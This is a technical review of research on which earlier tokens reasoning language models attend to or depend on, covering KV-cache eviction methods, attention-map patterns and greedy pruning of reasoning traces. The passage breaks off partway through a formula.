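# Which parts of its own reasoning a language model rereads: evidence from deleting, skipping and evicting tokens

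## What it means for a model to reread its own reasoning

A large language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or, in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a single digit. At every step the model processes all the text so far, gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and appends one of them. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 work through a problem in writing before they answer it, and this writing is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing, including the instructions and the question. The trace is usually far longer than the prompt. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model generated about 5,300 tokens per competition-level maths problem, from prompts of roughly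 90 tokens, and 17,000 on harder contest problems.

A language model can draw on all earlier tokens when it generates a new one, but keeping them available takes memory. Researchers have therefore looked for tokens that a model can do without. They delete words from finished traces, train models on shortened traces, and remove stored tokens from memory while the model is still writing. Most of them aim to reduce computation, but their experiments also provide evidence about which parts of its own reasoning a model rereads. What counts as rereading depends on the mechanism.

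### Attention and the KV cache

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, use the expression ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5 as a toy problem. A model might write the trace "42 + 84 = 126. 126 × 4 = 504. 504 − 5 = 499." Suppose it has got as far as "126 × 4 =" and must now produce 504. (For simplicity, treat each number as one token.)

The model is a transformer, a stack of layers with several attention heads in each. In every head, each token has three vectors, or lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works roughly like a search term, the key like a catalogue card, and the value like the contents of the book on the shelf. The head compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far, its own included, turns the comparisons into weights, and returns a weighted average of the values:

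$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_t=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here *t* is the newest token, *i* and *j* run over the tokens so far, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The fraction is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1, so the attention weight α is the share of this head's reading that goes to one token.

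Suppose one head, just before 504, reads from only three places, with scores (the exponents in the formula) of 2 for the first 126, 2 for the second 126, and 0 for the full stop between them. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are about 0.47 for each 126 and 0.06 for the full stop. A real head spreads its weights over thousands of tokens, and a model has hundreds of heads.

A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens never change its key or value. The model can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. This avoids recomputing every key and value at every step, but the cache grows in proportion to the text (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025, *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*), since each token adds an entry in every layer and head. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured an average peak cache size of 3.24 GB per contest problem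 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. A server that handles many requests at once soon runs out of memory, which is why so much of the evidence comes from people trying to shrink the cache.

A transformer rereads a token by giving weight to the vectors stored for it rather than to the word itself, and those vectors can hold information about more than that token. In the lowest layer, the key and value of the second 126 depend only on that token and its position. In higher layers, they also depend on what the lower layers read from earlier positions, so they may contain some information about "42 + 84".

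### Four claims about one token

"The model rereads this token" can mean at least four things, and the first 126 in the trace shows how they come apart.

Rereading can mean that later tokens attend to earlier reasoning, with some head giving it a sizeable weight. This is the easiest claim to check, because anyone with access to the model can record the weights, but also the easiest to overinterpret. In the example, both copies of 126 get a weight of 0.47. If the first copy is removed from the cache, the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens, as *MomentKV* (2026) describes for eviction methods generally. The second copy rises to 0.88 and the full stop to 0.12. If the two copies have similar value vectors, the head's output barely changes, so the head can do without either copy even though it attended to both.

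A low attention weight doesn't prove that a token is unused either. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, so a token with a small weight and a very large value can still change the output. A token's weight can also rise later. *LazyEviction* (2025) documents tokens, including problem conditions and intermediate results, that lose their weight for a while and then regain it. *AvoKV-E* (2026) likewise reports tokens that get little attention early on but are read strongly later.

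Rereading a token can also mean that the answer depends on the token's text. To test this, we delete the token, give the model the remaining text, and see whether the answer changes. A token is load-bearing if removing it changes the answer or lowers accuracy, but only under a stated kind of removal, because the result depends on what else stays. If only one 126 is deleted, the other copy still supplies the number. If both are deleted, the model may fail at the multiplication, so single removals can miss a dependence that a joint removal exposes. The model may also still succeed, since it can add 42 and 84 again from the prompt.

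A much stronger claim is that no model could learn to do without the token. A model trained on traces that begin at "126 × 4" might learn to do the addition in a single step, and a capable one may write 499 with no trace at all. Training on traces with tokens removed can disprove the claim, because if accuracy holds, the missing tokens were dispensable. But it can't prove the claim, because if accuracy falls, a better training method might still have preserved it.

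The models in *MEMENTO* illustrate the second case. Kontonis and colleagues train a model to end each block of reasoning with a short summary, after which the model can no longer see the block. After ordinary supervised training, their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 57.3% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a US maths contest, against 64.7% for a control trained on the same traces without summaries. A further round of reinforcement learning, which the control did not get, raised the score to 64.9%, so the earlier gap did not show that the model needed to keep its blocks in view. This result applies only to removing blocks that have already been summarised, and the model still had to write every block.

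Finally, the claim can be that the token's cache entry must stay in memory for a certain time. The entries for "42 + 84" have to be there while the model works out 126, but Muennighoff and colleagues point out that afterwards only the result matters for the next operation. An entry may also have to stay although its text hardly matters. A transformer's first few tokens typically act as attention sinks, which receive large weights whatever their content, because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing useful to attend to. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another such group, a small fraction of entries with abnormally large values, whose loss sends models into repetitive loops.

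### Deleting text and evicting entries

To delete a token, an experimenter removes it from the text and has the model process the rest from scratch, so the later keys and values carry no influence from it. The words that followed it stay the same. For example, deleting "42 + 84 = 126" from a finished trace leaves the 504 further on, although the model wrote it with the addition in view. Deletion from a finished trace therefore tests whether a model can reach the answer from the remaining words. Only fresh generation can test whether it could have written those words without the missing ones.

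Eviction acts on the cache, usually while the model is still writing. In the common scheme, which Cheong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *KV-Rescue*, set out formally, a method scores each entry, often by the attention it has received, keeps the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed budget and discards the rest. No later step can read a discarded entry unless the model recomputes or retrieves it. Methods usually make the choice separately in every layer and head, so a token can vanish from one head and remain in another. (Some other methods keep every entry and merely skip most of them at each step. They save computation but not memory, and a token they skip now is still there to read later.)

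By the time a token is evicted, it has already affected the tokens that came after it. If a method evicts "42 + 84 = 126" after the model has written 126 a second time, the second 126 keeps its own cache entry, including any information that entry took from the addition.

Kontonis and colleagues measured how much this can matter in one trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which wrote each summary with the block in view. In the ordinary condition, they removed the block's cache entries and kept the summary's. In the other, they discarded the whole cache and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone, which amounts to deleting the block. The summaries had the same words in both conditions. On AIME 2024, the model scored 66.1% with the original summary entries and 50.8% with the recomputed ones.

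The size of that gap is uncertain because the test has 30 problems, with 64 runs of each in one condition and 8 in the other. The model had also trained only on summaries whose entries it computed with the block in view, so part of the loss may come from recomputed entries being unfamiliar to it. Still, a 15-point difference between two versions of the same words is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has only the words to work from.

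In a companion experiment, the team looked for the leftover information directly. They planted a random five-digit passcode in one block of a real trace, then trained a small network to predict the digits from the keys and values of the summaries.

- From the summary of that same block, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode, the network got 60–70% of the digits right.
- From the next summary, which the model wrote after the block had left the cache, it got 26.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 23.0% for the 32-billion one. Guessing gives 10%.
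- From a summary that came before the block, it did no better than guessing.

The leftover signal was nearly absent in an early layer and strongest in the last, as expected if higher layers blend in more of what came before. The fact that a network can recover the digits does not prove that the model uses them, and the accuracy gap above is better evidence of whether it does.

When a model can read only the latest W tokens, information can still travel up to W tokens in each layer, so its theoretical reach is W × L for L layers. Muennighoff and colleagues put the practical reach at about 1.5 × W. For a window of 4,096 tokens and 36 layers, that is roughly 6,000 tokens instead of 147,000. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* attributes the shortfall to dilution and to residual connections, which carry each token's own vector from layer to layer, so that information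 from other tokens shrinks exponentially with each hop. Over a trace of 17,000 tokens, an evicted token's influence through the entries would therefore mostly run out, and anything still in use would have to reappear in the text.

Good accuracy after eviction is therefore weaker evidence that a token's text was unnecessary than good accuracy after deletion, because the surviving entries may still hold some of its content. Poor accuracy after eviction is also ambiguous, since the method may have evicted a sink or one of the abnormally large values, which would damage the computation without removing anything the solution needed.

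### How much is gone

The keep fraction is the share of a trace's tokens that remains, so 0.6 means that 40% were removed. N× compression means the cache is cut to 1/N of the size it would otherwise reach, so 4× keeps a quarter. Papers use "compression ratio" for both, and sometimes for the share removed. Kontonis and colleagues report a ratio of 0.16 for summaries that are 16% as long as the blocks they summarize, and in the same sentence give "4–6×" for the same kind of quantity. Chen and colleagues define the ratio as the share of entries evicted, so their 0.75 is a 4× cut. A "compression ratio of 0.9" could therefore mean that 90% was kept or that 90% was removed.

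Eviction studies often state a budget K, the number of entries a method may keep, so the compression ratio depends on how much the model writes. Wang and colleagues allow 1,024 entries per head on one maths benchmark and describe this as about 4× compression. Based on the trace lengths they report under full attention (nothing evicted), the ratio is closer to 5× for their smallest Qwen3 model and 2.6× for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which writes about half as much. The budget may also not count every entry kept. Cheong and colleagues set a budget of 64 but also protect the 128 most recent tokens, so the cache holds up to 192.

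### The benchmarks

Nearly all the accuracy figures come from a handful of public test sets:

- GSM8K: grade-school maths word problems.
- MATH-500: 500 competition-level problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year.
- GPQA-Diamond: 198 graduate-level science questions, meant to be hard to answer by searching the web.
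- LiveCodeBench: programming problems, where the model's code passes or fails when it runs against tests.

Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, note that sets like GSM8K and MATH-500 suit this research because the questions are short and the model's own text fills the cache. AIME is the hardest of the maths sets and the noisiest, as one problem is worth 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on contest problems had a standard deviation of two to five points between runs, even with 60 problems in each set, compared with about one point or less on MATH-500. A three-point difference on a single AIME run therefore means very little.

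## Which earlier tokens receive attention as the trace grows

Researchers usually plot attention weights as an attention map, a grid for one head in one layer. Each row stands for a new token, each column for an earlier one, and the shade of a cell shows the attention weight. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes some shapes in the maps of Qwen3-8B. A vertical line means that many later tokens attend to the same earlier token, and a horizontal line means that one new token attends to many earlier ones. A short diagonal streak appears when the model copies an earlier passage, because each new token attends to its counterpart in the original.

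### Tokens that attract attention and then lose it

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity*, looked for such shapes in maths solutions. They inspected maps by eye across the 28 layers and 28 heads of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, on 100 MATH-500 problems. In more than 70% of the maps, the head read mainly the first few tokens and the most recent ones, with little sign of rereading in between. In 20–25%, they found what they call milestone tokens. Many later tokens read a milestone for a while, then the attention fades and does not return. Another 1–2% of maps contained phoenix tokens, which received little attention for more than 128 steps and then regained it. The phoenix tokens were mostly in the prompt. (The model has 784 heads, so 100 problems yield 78,400 maps, and the percentages are presumably estimates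 from a sample.)

Hu and colleagues compare milestones to lemmas in a proof, and illustrate them with a problem asking for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), which are its distance *r* from the origin and its angle θ. The model writes the formula for *r* and computes √(0² + 3²) = 3. It notes that the usual formula for θ would divide by zero, so it uses the point's position on the positive y-axis to get θ = π/2. Then it combines the two as (3, π/2) and repeats this as the final answer.

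The published example has six numbered milestones. The first three come early in the solution, and later tokens attend to them while the model works out the rest. Attention to these three fades when the fourth and fifth appear, as the model assembles the coordinates. The sixth, at the final answer, attends only to the fourth and fifth.

In this example, attention to the early milestones may have faded because the model no longer needed them or just because they were further away. Tokens four and five are the most useful for the final answer, but they are also the closest. Several of the numbers also stand beside colons, such as the one that introduces the final answer, rather than beside a value. If the colons are the milestones, the heads are reading information those positions have gathered from earlier text, since a colon has no numerical content of its own.

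### The last-read rule

Hu and colleagues based an eviction method, RaaS, on this pattern. RaaS gives each cache entry a timestamp and updates it to the current step whenever a new token's attention weight on that entry exceeds a threshold α. When the cache is full, RaaS evicts the entry with the oldest timestamp. It never evicts the prompt, because phoenix tokens tend to be there.

In the paper's small example, the cache holds five tokens. At step 4, the second token's weight is below α, so its timestamp doesn't change. At step 5, its weight rises above α and its timestamp becomes 5. At step 6 the cache is full, so RaaS evicts the third token, which now has the oldest timestamp, and keeps the second, even though its weight was below α at step 4.

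H2O, an earlier method, instead ranks tokens by the total attention they have received. A token that got a weight of 0.3 at each of ten early steps has a total of 3, and a newer token that gets 0.1 per step needs 30 steps to match it. Hu and colleagues argue that H2O therefore keeps old milestones too long and discards newer ones that are still needed.

The tests of RaaS used four models, the first 200 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH-500 and a collection of past AIME problems, and cache budgets of 64 to 1,024 tokens. A budget of 1,024 was generally enough to match full attention. RaaS did about as well as Quest, which keeps every entry in memory and reads only a selection, and better than H2O or a method that keeps only the first and latest tokens. At small budgets RaaS did badly, because the protected prompt took up most of the cache.

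These results support RaaS as a way to save memory, but they are weak evidence about milestones. RaaS differs from H2O in its timestamps and its protected prompt, and either could explain the gain. The tested version also evicted blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens, using an estimated attention score for each block, so it did not track individual milestones. Hu and colleagues show that on MATH-500, a model using H2O with a budget of 128 loses track of its reasoning and continues until it hits the 4,000-token limit. They attribute this to the loss of milestones, but a cache that small loses nearly everything else as well. Isolating the effect of milestones would require evicting only them and comparing the result with evicting an equal number of other tokens.

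### Tokens that regain attention

*LazyEviction* reports nearly the opposite pattern. It examines attention maps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and finds that more than 80% contain recurring tokens, which lose attention and later regain it. In the MATH-500 problem it annotates, some of these tokens are in the prompt and others are intermediate results in the trace.

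The maximum recurrence interval is the longest gap between two successive steps at which a token's attention weight exceeds a threshold α. If a token's weight exceeds α at steps 10, 11, 12 and 60, its interval is 48. Across the models and datasets tested, over 90% of tokens had an interval above 1. Most intervals were short compared with the trace. For the Qwen model on MATH-500, where a trace can reach 8,000 tokens, 80% of tokens had an interval under 175.

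The eviction method scores each token from two quantities, the number of steps Δ since its weight last exceeded α and its maximum recurrence interval M:

$$I=\exp(-\Delta/M)+\frac{1}{M}$$

A token whose M is still 0 scores zero. RaaS treats two tokens alike if both were last read 24 steps ago. If one has an interval of 48, it scores 0.61 + 0.02 = 0.63, because going 24 steps without being read is normal for it. If the other has an interval of 3, it scores almost nothing on the first term and 0.33 on the second, so LazyEviction would evict it first. LazyEviction also evicts only every W steps and always keeps the latest W tokens, which leaves time to see whether a token recurs.

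The table gives the distilled Llama model's accuracy, in per cent, with a cache budget of half the average combined length of the prompt and output. The TOVA method keeps the tokens with the highest attention at the current step.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 74.7 | 62.0 |
| LazyEviction | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| TOVA | 66.3 | 56.2 |
| H2O | 62.2 | 56.0 |
| RaaS | 39.9 | 58.2 |

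The collapse of RaaS on GSM8K is weak evidence about whether milestones exist. Prompt and output together averaged only 344 tokens, so the budget was about 172 tokens, and the prompt took up 86 of them. On MATH-500, where the prompt took up a bit over a quarter of the budget, RaaS came second. On the distilled Qwen model, which writes longer traces, RaaS lost 5.4 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH-500, while LazyEviction lost 1.7 and 1.8.

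With a budget of 192 on GSM8K, LazyEviction scored 73.6%. It scored 69.7% without the first term of its formula, which tracks recurrence, and TOVA scored 71.3% when it also evicted only every 25 steps. Tracking recurrence therefore added roughly two to four points on that test. That is a useful gain for an eviction method, but it does not establish that a model depends on most of the tokens that count as recurring.

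### Whether the two findings conflict

Hu and colleagues report that 1–2% of maps contain tokens whose attention returns, while LazyEviction reports more than 80%. Much of the gap probably comes from how each paper defines a return.

A phoenix token must receive little attention for more than 128 steps, whereas LazyEviction gives a token an interval above 1 if its weight drops below α for a single step. Hu and colleagues also judged attention by eye, so a token had to stand out on the map, while LazyEviction counts any crossing of α, which is 0.0001 for the distilled Qwen model. That model's text averages about 3,000 tokens on MATH-500, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token about 0.0003. A token can therefore count as read with a third of an even share, and its weight can fall below α and rise back above it without a change that a person would notice on a map.

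The length of the gap can't explain the whole difference, however. If 80% of tokens have an interval under 175, the other 20% stayed below α for longer than the 128 steps that define a phoenix token. The rest must come from the level of attention or from the models.

There are good reasons to think recurrence depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B goes almost straight to the answer in the polar-coordinates problem, while the distilled models imitate DeepSeek-R1. The LazyEviction paper links recurrence to verification, backtracking and summarising, which send a model back to earlier results. Copying may also contribute. When a model restates a value, some attention heads read the earlier copy token by token, so those tokens count as recurring.

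So the two findings are mostly compatible. Hu and colleagues' stronger claim, that a milestone never regains high attention, probably does not hold for models that recheck their work. Applying both criteria to the same maps would show how much of the difference is due to the model. The practical disagreement is narrower: whether protecting the prompt is enough. LazyEviction's example suggests that some results in the trace also need protecting, but it is only one annotated problem.

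Any particular threshold for counting a token as read is hard to justify. The RaaS paper gives α as 0.01 in some places and 0.0001 in others. It also suggests stamping the top half of all tokens at each step, which would count any token with above-median attention as read. LazyEviction varied α from 0.00001 to 0.001 on the distilled Qwen model, and accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 90.8%. Because accuracy changed so little, it provides little evidence for any one definition of reading.

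### Attention over longer distances

The traces in these studies are fairly short. The distilled Llama model averaged 258 tokens on GSM8K and 584 on MATH-500. In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) used traces of about 17,000 tokens, which Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. They asked whether the final answer attends less to important conclusions the further back they are.

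Near and distant conclusions differ in content as well as distance, so Lei and colleagues isolated the effect of distance by keeping the conclusions fixed and moving the answer. A larger model marked five to seven key insights in each trace. The researchers then inserted line breaks and spaces between an insight and the answer, increasing the distance by up to 40%. They measured attention scores before the softmax because adding tokens shrinks the existing tokens' weights after it, even when their scores are unchanged. At the maximum distance, the insights' average score had dropped by 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B. In Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, it had dropped by 3.3% in the last layer that can attend to the full text.

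The decline was consistent, but its size is hard to interpret. Attention weights depend on the differences between scores, so if the filler lowered the scores of all earlier tokens by the same amount, the insights would keep their share relative to those tokens. The effect of a given percentage drop also depends on the starting score. A 19.2% drop from a score of 2 multiplies a token's term in the softmax by about 0.68, while the same drop from a score of 10 multiplies it by about 0.15. Measuring ordinary sentences at the same distance would be a useful control. The answer token also attends to the filler, so its query may change for reasons other than distance.

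In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to the correct answer after different kinds of text. It was 0.512 with the full trace and 0.545 with a list of key insights added to the trace, which fits the idea that a nearby copy is easier to use. With the insights alone it was 0.387, but it was only 0.127 when they kept the insights and replaced the trace with random tokens of the same length. The irrelevant text lowered the probability even though the insights were available, so distance can't be the only thing that makes earlier conclusions hard to use.

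Other evidence suggests that the question regains influence partway through the trace. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of the prompt and trace one at a time and measured how much less probable each later step became. The prompt strongly affected the first steps, then gradually mattered less. Its influence began to grow again around 20–40% of the way through and peaked at 50–80%, with later peaks on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model has reached an answer by then and is checking it against the question, but they say they still need to confirm this. Three of their four models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured the effect of removal rather than attention, so their results independently support the claim that the prompt becomes useful again.

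Even the first word of a trace can keep its influence. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) compares traces that begin with different words, such as "First" and "Alright", but continue with the same text. It measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities at each later position. On GSM8K, and for several pairs of words, positions where the swap changes these probabilities more also give more attention to the first word. The swap's effect can peak again after the first 50 positions. This comparison follows one token over time, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different tokens.

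### From attention to importance

Eviction methods like RaaS and H2O assume that tokens receiving more attention matter more to the rest of the trace. The clearest problem for this assumption is the attention sink, usually the first token, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, which gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

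*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a natural sink because every later token can read it, while it can read only itself. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens mix. If every token took in information from all the others at every layer, their vectors would become too similar.

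If a head gives 46.7% of its weight to a sink and a method evicts that sink, every other token's contribution grows by a factor of about 1.9. The head's output then changes sharply, although no information about the problem has been lost. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) describes recent work which argues that the sink encodes global information that affects what the model writes.

Sinks can also distort measurements of attention over distance. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls as tokens get further apart. In their Llama model with about a billion parameters, it fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off, but at a distance of exactly 100 it jumped to more than three times its value at 5, because their sampling happened to land on the first token of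 the text, which is a sink. They left that distance out, but where the overlap is less obvious, researchers could easily mistake a sink for long-range rereading.

Averaging attention over heads can also mislead. In a model with 784 heads, a single head that gives 90% of its attention to one token adds only about 0.001 to that token's average, roughly what each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. Yet that head may be doing the rereading a researcher is looking for. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models count items scattered through a long prompt by listing them in the trace, and individual heads attend to the next item in the prompt just before the model writes it. The results also depend on which heads a researcher selects. *Thought Anchors* (2025) concentrates on "receiver heads", which focus on particular earlier sentences, and finds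 that sentences about planning, uncertainty and checking get the most attention, while sentences that carry out computations get very little. LazyEviction's annotated map, by contrast, highlights intermediate results.

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's output before reasoning models existed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts 2019 experiments in which Serrano and Smith found that removing high-attention tokens often changed little, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused complete failures. Much of this early work used text classifiers, and Dangal and Shakya note that other researchers disputed whether it ruled out attention as an explanation. Dangal and Shakya also ran a more direct test on models that generate text. They raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head,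 which increased average attention to them by 16–24%, and checked whether predictions improved. In two models nothing changed, in a third the gains and losses cancelled out, and in a fourth predictions got worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that a token matters because of the information its vectors hold, not the attention it receives, and they warn against evicting tokens by attention score. The warning is reasonable, but their experiment only partly supports it, because it gave tokens more attention than they normally get instead of removing them. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and the texts were encyclopaedia articles rather than reasoning traces. The paper also uses a memory test to argue that how quickly attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but the results suggest that it does.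 Attention fell faster in the Llama model than in Meta's OPT-1.3B, and the Llama model scored lower at a distance of 80 tokens (58.5% against 84%).

Wei and colleagues compared ways of ranking the steps in actual reasoning traces by importance. For each step, they ranked the earlier steps, removed the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much less probable the step became. A better ranking produces a bigger drop. They compared rankings based on real removals with rankings from an estimate that takes less compute, which sets a step's attention weights to zero in one layer and passes the result through a shortcut to the output. On GSM8K, the best attention estimate achieved between 35% and 51% of the score of real removal, depending on the model. The shortcut accounts for part of the shortfall, because a version of the *Thought Anchors* method, which masks a whole sentence and runs the full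 model again, came much closer. On the distilled Llama model, it scored 196, compared with 231 for real removal and 107 for the shortcut estimate.

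## Deleting single tokens from a finished trace: equations stay, connecting words go

Wei and colleagues removed whole steps from a trace, whereas Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, removed single tokens. Their method, greedy pruning, repeatedly deletes the least important remaining token from a finished trace. The order of deletion ranks the tokens, and sorting them by type shows which kinds of text are deleted first.

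### How greedy pruning works

The method needs a question, a reasoning trace, its answer and a model to score them, which Singh and Hakkani-Tür call the pruner. The pruner doesn't write anything. It processes a fixed text and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token after the ones before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the text's log-likelihood, a negative number that is closer to zero when the text is more probable. The procedure is:

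1. Start with the complete trace.
2. For each remaining token, take out that token alone and compute the log-likelihood of what is left.
3. Permanently delete the token whose removal leaves the highest log-likelihood, and record its place in the order.
4. Return to step 2 with the shorter trace, and stop at the chosen keep fraction.

The result depends on which text the log-likelihood covers. Let *Q* be the question, *A* the answer and *R*<sub>K</sub> the trace tokens that remain. Singh and Hakkani-Tür use two objectives:

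$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ANS}}=\log P(A\mid Q,R_K),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{JOINT}}=\log P(R_K,A\mid Q)$$

The answer-only objective allows any deletion that leaves the answer probable. The joint objective, which is the study's default, also penalises deletions that make the remaining reasoning improbable.

With "So" added, the toy trace from earlier becomes "So 42 + 84 = 126. 126 × 4 = 504. 504 − 5 = 499." All likelihoods in this example are invented. The trace and answer together have a log-likelihood of −10.00, and the answer alone has −0.10, a probability of about 90%. The table compares three possible first deletions.

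| Deleted token | Its own log-probability | Loss in later reasoning | Loss in the answer | Joint score afterwards | Answer-only score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | −1.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −8.80 | −0.10 |
| "+" | −0.10 | 4.00 | 0.01 | −13.91 | −0.11 |
| first "504" | −0.10 | 2.00 | 0.02 | −11.92 | −0.12 |

"So" is deleted first under both objectives. Deleting it even raises the joint score above −10.00, because the sum no longer includes its log-probability. The comparison is still fair because all the candidates at a given step have the same length. The two objectives rank the other two tokens differently. Deleting the plus sign gives the lowest joint score, because "42 84 = 126" is odd text. The answer-only scores barely differ between candidates, since 499 is still in the trace and the model can copy it.

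### Which tokens survive

Singh and Hakkani-Tür analysed 1,000 traces from GSM8K. In the main analysis, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote the traces and pruned them under the joint objective. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then assigned every token to one of six categories. When it labelled the same traces again, the labels matched on more than 90% of tokens on average, and a manual check of 20 traces found no systematic errors.

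If pruning ignored categories, a keep fraction of 0.6 would leave about 60% of the tokens in each. The table compares each category's actual share with that uniform rate.

| Category | Examples | Share kept under the joint objective |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic mathematics | digits, operators, currency signs | far above uniform throughout |
| References | she, it, this | far below uniform, with most gone early |
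| Arithmetic in words | half, total, per | below uniform |
| Names and objects | Natalia, wallet, pages | near uniform |
| Narration | first, so, we need to | near uniform |
| Grammar | articles, prepositions, punctuation | near uniform |

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, writing and pruning its own traces, produced a similar order.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür summarise this as keeping symbolic computation and removing "referential, descriptive, and linguistic scaffolding". That holds for pronouns, but connecting words such as "so" and "first" count as narration, which is deleted at about the average rate. They are deleted much sooner than equations, but not first.

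There is a gap between "half" and "÷ 2" even though both can express the same operation. One possible reason is that a trace often describes a calculation in words and then writes it as an equation, which makes the description redundant. The description can't replace the equation as easily, because "half of the total" doesn't contain the numbers.

The pattern weakens under the answer-only objective. Symbols are still kept more often than average and pronouns are still deleted early, but both are closer to the uniform rate. Arithmetic in words, names and narration are kept at roughly the uniform rate. Much of the difference between categories therefore comes from requiring the remaining reasoning to be probable, which is a poor test of whether the answer depends on a token.

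The toy example suggests why. A GSM8K trace normally reaches the final number, and if that number stays in the text, deleting most other tokens hardly changes the answer's probability. The ranking of tokens then depends on tiny differences, which need not match the token categories.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür also had the weaker Llama-2-7B prune the Qwen traces. It treated symbols and pronouns as before, but names went from slightly under-retained to over-retained. It also deleted grammar words sooner and kept arithmetic in words at closer to the uniform rate. So the treatment of symbols and pronouns looks fairly robust, but the order of the middle categories depends partly on which model does the scoring.

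### Rankings change as the trace shrinks

Greedy pruning would take much less computation if the pruner could score each token once and delete tokens in that order. Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested whether such a ranking would hold as pruning went on. At each stage, they compared the tokens that greedy pruning deleted next with those that two rankings would have picked, one computed from the full trace and the other from the trace at a keep fraction 10 percentage points higher. The more recent ranking matched the deletions better at every keep fraction, and its advantage was largest midway through pruning.

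This can happen when a trace contains redundant tokens. A token, such as either copy of 126 in the toy trace, can look dispensable until its duplicate is deleted, and scoring the tokens only once misses that change.

The process is still greedy. It never restores a token or considers deleting two together. Removing a whole redundant clause might do almost no harm even though removing only its first word does a lot, because the rest of the clause then reads badly. Singh and Hakkani-Tür accept that the surviving set of tokens may not be the best one of its size.

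### Predicting the rankings from attention

The attention results in the previous section were discouraging, but a combination of heads may be more informative than total attention. For each token, Singh and Hakkani-Tür recorded the average attention it received from later tokens in every head of Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained a small neural network on these averages from 200 GSM8K traces to predict the log-likelihood after each token's deletion. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values on 1,000 other traces.

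This suggests that attention carries a lot of information about which tokens greedy pruning will delete. It is weaker evidence that later steps reread the surviving tokens, for three reasons. The average includes attention from the very next tokens, which may only be finishing the same equation. Some heads also respond to particular kinds of token, so the network could partly learn to recognise digits and operators and give them their typical scores. And the network predicts a total for the whole text, which is lower for longer traces, so the correlation would be inflated if it pools tokens from traces of different lengths.

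*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports a similar result for whole reasoning steps. The paper trains probes, small predictors that read a model's internal activations, to identify important steps, and finds that the activations are more informative than the text of the steps. Both results show that a model's internals contain usable signals of importance, but not that the model itself uses them.

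### Surprisal as a rival explanation

Equations might survive deletion because the model can't guess their symbols, even if no later step reads them. Numbers seem like the unpredictable part of a trace, and words like "so" seem like filler.

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unexpected token has high surprisal. Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested a method that deletes the tokens with the lowest surprisal first. It removed symbols early and kept narration and arithmetic written in words. Symbols are therefore mostly easy to predict, so high surprisal doesn't explain why greedy pruning keeps them. After "126 × 4 =", for example, a competent model gives 504 almost all the probability, whereas the next sentence could begin with "So", "Then" or "Next".

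The joint objective in fact pushes the other way. Deleting token *i* changes the joint log-likelihood by

$$\Delta_i=s_i-D_i$$

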